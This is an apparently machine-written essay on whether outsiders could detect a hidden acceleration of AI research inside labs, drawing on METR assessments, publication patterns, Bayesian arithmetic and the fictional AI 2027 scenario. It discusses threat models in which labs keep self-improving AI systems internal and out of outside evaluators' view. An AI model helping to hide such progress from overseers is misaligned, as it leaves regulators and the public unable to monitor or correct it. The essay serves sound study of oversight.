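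They think a finished model's score depends on how well its base model predicts each token (its loss) and how well the model uses many tokens together, such as by reasoning at length and correcting itself. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models became much better at using long chains of reasoning while their loss hardly changed. In 2026, their loss fell quickly. If the gains from longer reasoning slowed at the same time, the overall score could keep rising steadily. Both indices combine the two kinds of progress because they let models use as many tokens as are useful.

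In a made-up example, a company's score rises by 15 points in 2025, all from better use of reasoning, and by another 15 in 2026, 10 of them from better pretraining. The index shows a straight line through both years, so an outsider would not notice that the source of the progress had changed.

This explanation is plausible but easy to fit to almost any data, because METR has not published a separate measurement of how well models use extra tokens. Researchers could test it by giving OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 the same hard questions and making them answer without any reasoning. If METR's researchers are right, those scores should start rising faster in 2026 even though the ordinary ones don't. METR describes such notes as unfinished research that gets less review than its reports, and the note doesn't necessarily represent the organization's view.

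Even the public measures showed rapid progress. Two days before OpenAI published its loss figures, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) released METR's evaluations of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to KIberblick, they estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR concluded that the public data did not rule out a drastic acceleration of AI research over the next few years.

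### Evaluators who saw more than they could publish

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It included scores for unreleased models on the AECI, Anthropic's combined capability measure. In September, Anthropic had described its recent progress as a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, followed by improvement at the old rate. METR, which had better access than any reader of Anthropic's system cards, disagreed that there had been only a jump.

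METR's conclusions changed some well-informed people's minds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that the assessment, taken at face value, meant AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected, and that the speedup was growing faster than he had thought. He now expects full automation of AI research to come sooner, and he changed his estimate of how likely progress would be to keep accelerating after that by a smaller amount.

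Readers could not check much of this because METR was allowed to share almost none of the relevant data, according to the LessWrong user dprkay (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's graph without its trend lines and with different groups of models. dprkay thinks the points also fit a jump with the Mythos models followed by a moderate acceleration, to about 1.63 times the earlier slope. Two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones and differed from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay takes these to be different versions of the same pretrained models, but that is a guess without more detail from METR or Anthropic.

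The missing data matters because the acceleration has another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People attributed the later speedup to AI agents helping with research, but it may have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI. If agents had also sped up progress across the field, one might expect the overall frontier to be moving four times as fast as it was before OpenAI's speedup, and it wasn't.

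Loss figures can help test this idea, because large-scale reinforcement learning hardly changes pretraining loss. If reinforcement learning were the whole explanation, Anthropic's scores should have accelerated while its loss kept falling at the old rate. The curve from December 4 seems to show loss falling faster in 2026, which counts against that. But the speedup is not very clear, and it came after the break in Anthropic's scores, so reinforcement learning could still explain the break itself.

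METR may have had these numbers a month before the public did. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said he had no private information but strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures, because anyone studying the pace of research would naturally ask for them.

How much evaluators can publish depends partly on labs' terms. In October 2026, Reuters reported that labs were seeking control over what outside evaluators publish about them. A lab can reasonably ask an evaluator to leave out details that would help a rival train a better model. But if it can also block unwelcome conclusions, readers will see a biased selection of evaluations, much as they do with DeepMind's papers.

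Evaluators could often report the pace of progress without revealing a model's exact abilities or how a lab built it. A statement that loss fell three times faster this year than last doesn't reveal the current loss, the model's size or the training method. OpenAI did something similar in 2023 when it published a GPT-4 graph that showed compute on a scale where GPT-4's was 1.

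## Would a sudden acceleration show in what a lab publishes?

Few outsiders get the access METR had at Anthropic, so people look for signs of acceleration in the papers a lab publishes. They tend to draw one of two inferences, and neither works well for today's AI labs. Some treat silence as evidence of a breakthrough, an idea that goes back to the Second World War, when a Soviet physicist noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American journals and suspected a bomb project. Others assume that a lab is making ordinary progress because it hasn't published anything startling.

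### Why labs keep quiet

Competition is an obvious reason for a lab not to publish its methods. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere about AI that could do AI research. Competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews as a reason for labs to keep such models to themselves, and security came up in six. The question was about models rather than papers, but a lab has even less reason to publish its methods, because it earns money from a released model and nothing from a paper.

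Patents give a lab little protection for its training methods, because it can't easily tell from a rival's finished model whether the rival used them. Mohamed Abdalla, whose doubts about Google's Transformer patents came up earlier, described the incentive in the article that Roughly Daily reproduces: "The company's job is to advance money."

Fear of misuse can lead even a group with nothing to sell to withhold research. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began to keep some of its findings private because it worried that they might help someone build an uncontrollable AI, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The secrecy was not a sign of a breakthrough, since MIRI said two years later that the research had largely failed.

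Labs also have security reasons to hide a sudden acceleration. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, points out that a foreign state could close most of the gap by stealing a model that automates AI research, so a lab with such a model might tighten security and say less about it. The lab might also want to hide the model from its own government, which could slow the lab down or nationalize it.

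Peer review also adds delays. If a lab posts its work on a blog while the conference version is under review, anyone who counts only conference papers will miss that work in the meantime.

Finally, a company may be silent because it has nothing to show. In 2015, John Ioannidis, who also counted the papers of AI startups, was the first to publicly question why the blood-testing company Theranos had no peer-reviewed studies. Its technology turned out to be a fraud.

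### How much does silence tell us?

Bayes' rule shows how much these other reasons matter. If B is a breakthrough and S is silence about a lab's main methods, then

P(B | S) = P(S | B) × P(B) / [P(S | B) × P(B) + P(S | no B) × P(no B)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 labs have made a breakthrough and 95 of those 100 keep quiet. If 10% of the other 900 labs are also quiet, that adds 90, so 95 of the 185 quiet labs, or 51%, have made a breakthrough. If 80% of the other 900 are quiet, that adds 720, and the share falls to 95 of 815, or 12%.

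| | Labs usually publish | Labs are usually silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of silence with a breakthrough | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of silence without one | 10% | 80% |
| Probability of a breakthrough before looking | 10% | 10% |
| Probability if the lab is silent | 51% | 12% |
| Probability if the lab publishes | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Today's frontier labs are much closer to the right-hand column. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a parameter count for its September 2026 models, so the lack of one in the next system card would not be evidence that anything had changed.

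By the same arithmetic, a paper from a secretive lab is stronger evidence than silence, since it lowers the probability of a recent breakthrough from 10% to under 3%. This assumes that the lab publishes its current methods. If it publishes last year's methods and hides this year's, the paper is weak evidence either way.

### More specific signals

A change in one lab's habits could still be informative. If a lab that has published steadily on five subjects stops publishing on one, general secrecy is a poor explanation, because it would have affected the other four too. But the lab may have lost interest in the subject. Roughly Daily links to a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind has dismantled its AlphaFold team, whose work on protein shapes won a Nobel Prize. If DeepMind now publishes less about proteins, the reorganization is enough to explain it.

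Anyone who watches many subjects will also see a lab stop publishing on some of them by chance. If each of 50 subjects has a 5% chance of being dropped in a given year for ordinary reasons, the chance that at least one is dropped is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Researchers who stop publishing may have discovered something valuable, but they may also have become managers, moved to a product team or left the lab. An outsider can often check whether someone has changed employers, but not what someone who stayed is working on.

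Withdrawals usually have mundane explanations, such as the sign error in three of OpenAI's math manuscripts. Delays are more interesting but harder to see, because a preprint shows only its release date. If a new paper tests only models from a year earlier, the lab may have held it back, or the authors may have been slow to write it up.

A sudden change of policy is easier to date. DeepMind's six-month embargo became public in April 2025. CSPaper's *What DeepMind's 6-Month Paper Embargo Tells Us About Big Tech's AI Future* attributes the remark "This is a company, not a university campus" to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. If he did say this, it supports the commercial explanation. The embargo also covered "strategic" work on generative AI in general, so it didn't point to any particular discovery.

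Anthropic made a more revealing change in June 2026, when it limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help users develop frontier language models, for example by building pretraining systems. Anthropic probably wouldn't have done this if the model were useless for such work, so the limits are decent evidence that it thought Fable 5 could speed up AI research, but not that the company had made a secret discovery.

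Several weak signals could be stronger evidence together than alone, but only if they have separate causes. Suppose a lab publishes less on a subject, its main authors on that subject stop publishing, and the remaining papers start to come out late. Suppose also that each of these is twice as likely after a breakthrough as without one. If the three signals are independent, they multiply the odds of a breakthrough by eight, which raises a 10% probability to 47%. If a single new publishing rule caused all three, they count as one signal, and the probability rises only to 18%.

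Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of such signals on AI labs. Strauss and colleagues came closest with their publication count. They suspected from DeepMind's falling output that it was holding papers back, but they didn't try to connect the fall to a discovery. A researcher could test the idea on OpenAI's reasoning models by listing everyone who had published on mathematical reasoning at OpenAI before the Q* story of November 2023, then checking whether they stopped publishing earlier than their colleagues. One positive result would prove little, but a negative one would be a good reason to doubt the method, which is supposed to detect advances like reasoning models.

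### How could rapid progress stay hidden?

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue that labs, which always have their best models before anyone else does, may increasingly keep those models to themselves. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, a lab may gain more by using it for its own research than by selling access to it. Keeping it internal also stops competitors from using it to catch up.

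Labs have kept capable systems to themselves before. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the danger with a calculation. They assume that a lab's algorithms now become 3 times as efficient each year, and that an internal AI system raises this to 9 times. The time t, in years, that the lab needs for what used to be a year's progress is then given by

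9ᵗ = 3, so t = 0.5

The lab makes a year's progress in six months. This has been called tripling the rate of progress, but the lab is only moving twice as fast. At three times the speed, it would make a year's progress in four months and a 27-fold gain per year. The lab can then use the improved system to build the next one. Outsiders can test a released model through a company's service, but not an internal one, so they could miss several rounds of improvement.

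*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines how this might go at a fictional company called OpenBrain.

| Month in 2027 | Inside OpenBrain | What the company releases or the press reveals |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 can triple the pace of algorithmic progress | No release |
| March | Agent-3 speeds it up 4 times | No release |
| June | The speedup reaches 10 times | No release |
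| July | Agent-3 keeps improving | A cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3 |
| September | Agent-4 speeds it up about 50 times | No release |
| October | Staff argue over whether to stop using Agent-4 | A whistleblower's memo in the New York Times |

At the June pace, a three-month delay would hide progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old rate. In the scenario, even Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain had promised it access before "deployment", which OpenBrain defined as external release.

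AI 2027 is a fictional scenario, not evidence that a sudden acceleration will happen. Its writers thought that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than it describes, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by 1.5 years. The scenario is useful because it shows how long its fictional lab, OpenBrain, could plausibly keep an acceleration secret. OpenBrain hides its best models for months, not years, and competition and a leak bring out some of the truth.

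AI workers could make a secret easier to keep. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that a lab could replace many junior researchers with AI systems, use other systems to watch for leaks and tell each team only what it needs to know. Methods now spread partly through researchers who talk at parties or take jobs at other companies, which AI systems don't do. Even so, the post calls a secret intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate) "somewhat unlikely, but plausible."

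### How could it come out?

Labs need money, and most have to sell something to get it. Financial pressure came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues as a reason to release even models that can do AI research. One startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

This is a good argument that labs will keep releasing models, but a weaker one that they will release their best. A lab could sell a smaller model trained on the answers of the one it keeps. Some investors also don't insist on a product: *AI Is Going Back to the Lab*, a trade-press article, describes money going to research companies that promise no product, timeline or revenue. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research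 internal, and only a fifth expected public release. (The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.)

Big computing projects are hard to hide, since anyone can buy a satellite picture of a data center. But the picture doesn't show whether the chips inside serve customers or run experiments. An outsider could in principle estimate whether a lab has far more capacity than its customers need, but labs don't publish enough about usage to make that estimate reliable.

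The better argument is what happened in 2026, when outsiders learned about unreleased models in several ways:

- Results. Huxiu's *AI"奥本海默"时刻* (2026), a Chinese news article, notes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 722 math manuscripts both came from models that nobody outside could use.
- Staff. Insiders described powerful internal models to Mills.
- The labs' own announcements. In August OpenAI disclosed that it was pausing parts of its work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

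None of this came from a conference paper. Outsiders learned much more from it about whether strong models existed than about how fast the labs were improving them.

Leaks may also fail to convince people. The forum post imagines a researcher announcing online that the company's AI is massively speeding up research. Many readers would dismiss this as hype because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. A commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the system doing research by itself or many internal messages.

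Others may learn of a sudden acceleration before the public does. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* compares a secret AI project to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The author guesses that labs typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it, and expects that gap to grow.

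### What would change either side's mind?

The AI Futures Project post says its argument would be wrong if the most powerful systems had to learn continuously from millions of customers, because a lab couldn't then build one in secret. The secrecy argument would also be weaker if labs kept releasing their best models within weeks, even after those models could do most AI research.

People who expect internal progress to become visible should change their minds if a lab releases a model far above the trend and turns out to have used a similar one internally for a year. A series of unusually large jumps between releases would also be evidence against their view, because a lab that speeds up internally but keeps its usual release schedule should improve more from each model to the next. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed would watch for an earlier sign, a lab's decision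 to keep a model internal to further its own research.

Most of this evidence would arrive late, so in the first months of a hidden acceleration, the public would see roughly what it normally sees.

### Have published discoveries accelerated?

In August 2026, METR researchers plotted public records of discoveries in several fields for *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They found a sharp acceleration in discoveries of software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. They also found a likely acceleration in mathematics, though it was hard to measure. None of their seven series on algorithms and optimization, which include the NanoGPT speedrun, showed a clear change.

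The METR researchers suggest that labs may be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. They also note that labs have announced many efficiency gains found with their own AI tools. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important piece of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But secrecy can't explain every one of the seven trends that show no acceleration. One tracks the chess program Stockfish, which has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. AI labs have little reason to hide a better chess program. Researchers may have spent far more on AI to find vulnerabilities than to improve chess programs.

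One of the seven series changed sharply within months. It tracked the best known value of the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Improvements after 2010 had lowered that value by a total of only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, about 50 times the combined earlier improvements since 2010, as Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A reader who had taken the flat line in August as evidence of ordinary progress would have had no warning of the drop.

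Counting papers would be even less useful. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that the number of arXiv papers had grown fastest in the AI category, but that papers in general didn't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems. Authors have been producing more papers since November 2022, mostly by working in larger groups. A surge in papers may therefore mean only that researchers have changed how they work.

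### Looking ahead or behind

Labs have reasons to exaggerate their progress as well as to hide it. Some of the more skeptical researchers in the interviews pointed out that labs answer to investors, not reviewers, and so have an incentive to overpromise. A reputation for being ahead also helps with hiring. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the goals that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made public: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Such goals show what a company hopes for, or wants others to think it can do, but not what it has built.

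A lab might understate its progress because it fears a public backlash, a government order to stop, or competitors who would work harder if they knew how far ahead it was. These fears would probably grow as its models improved, so the same lab might exaggerate modest progress and later play down a real breakthrough.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces a statement in which leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other labs say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. That goal gives them a reason to stress how fast AI is advancing. But they are also inviting restrictions on their own companies, which makes their warning more credible than an ordinary boast to investors.

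A lab can also keep a method secret while publicizing its results, and it can choose when to release them. A chart of mathematical discoveries by publication date would show a huge jump on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts. But OpenAI chose that date, and its model may have been producing proofs for weeks or months before.
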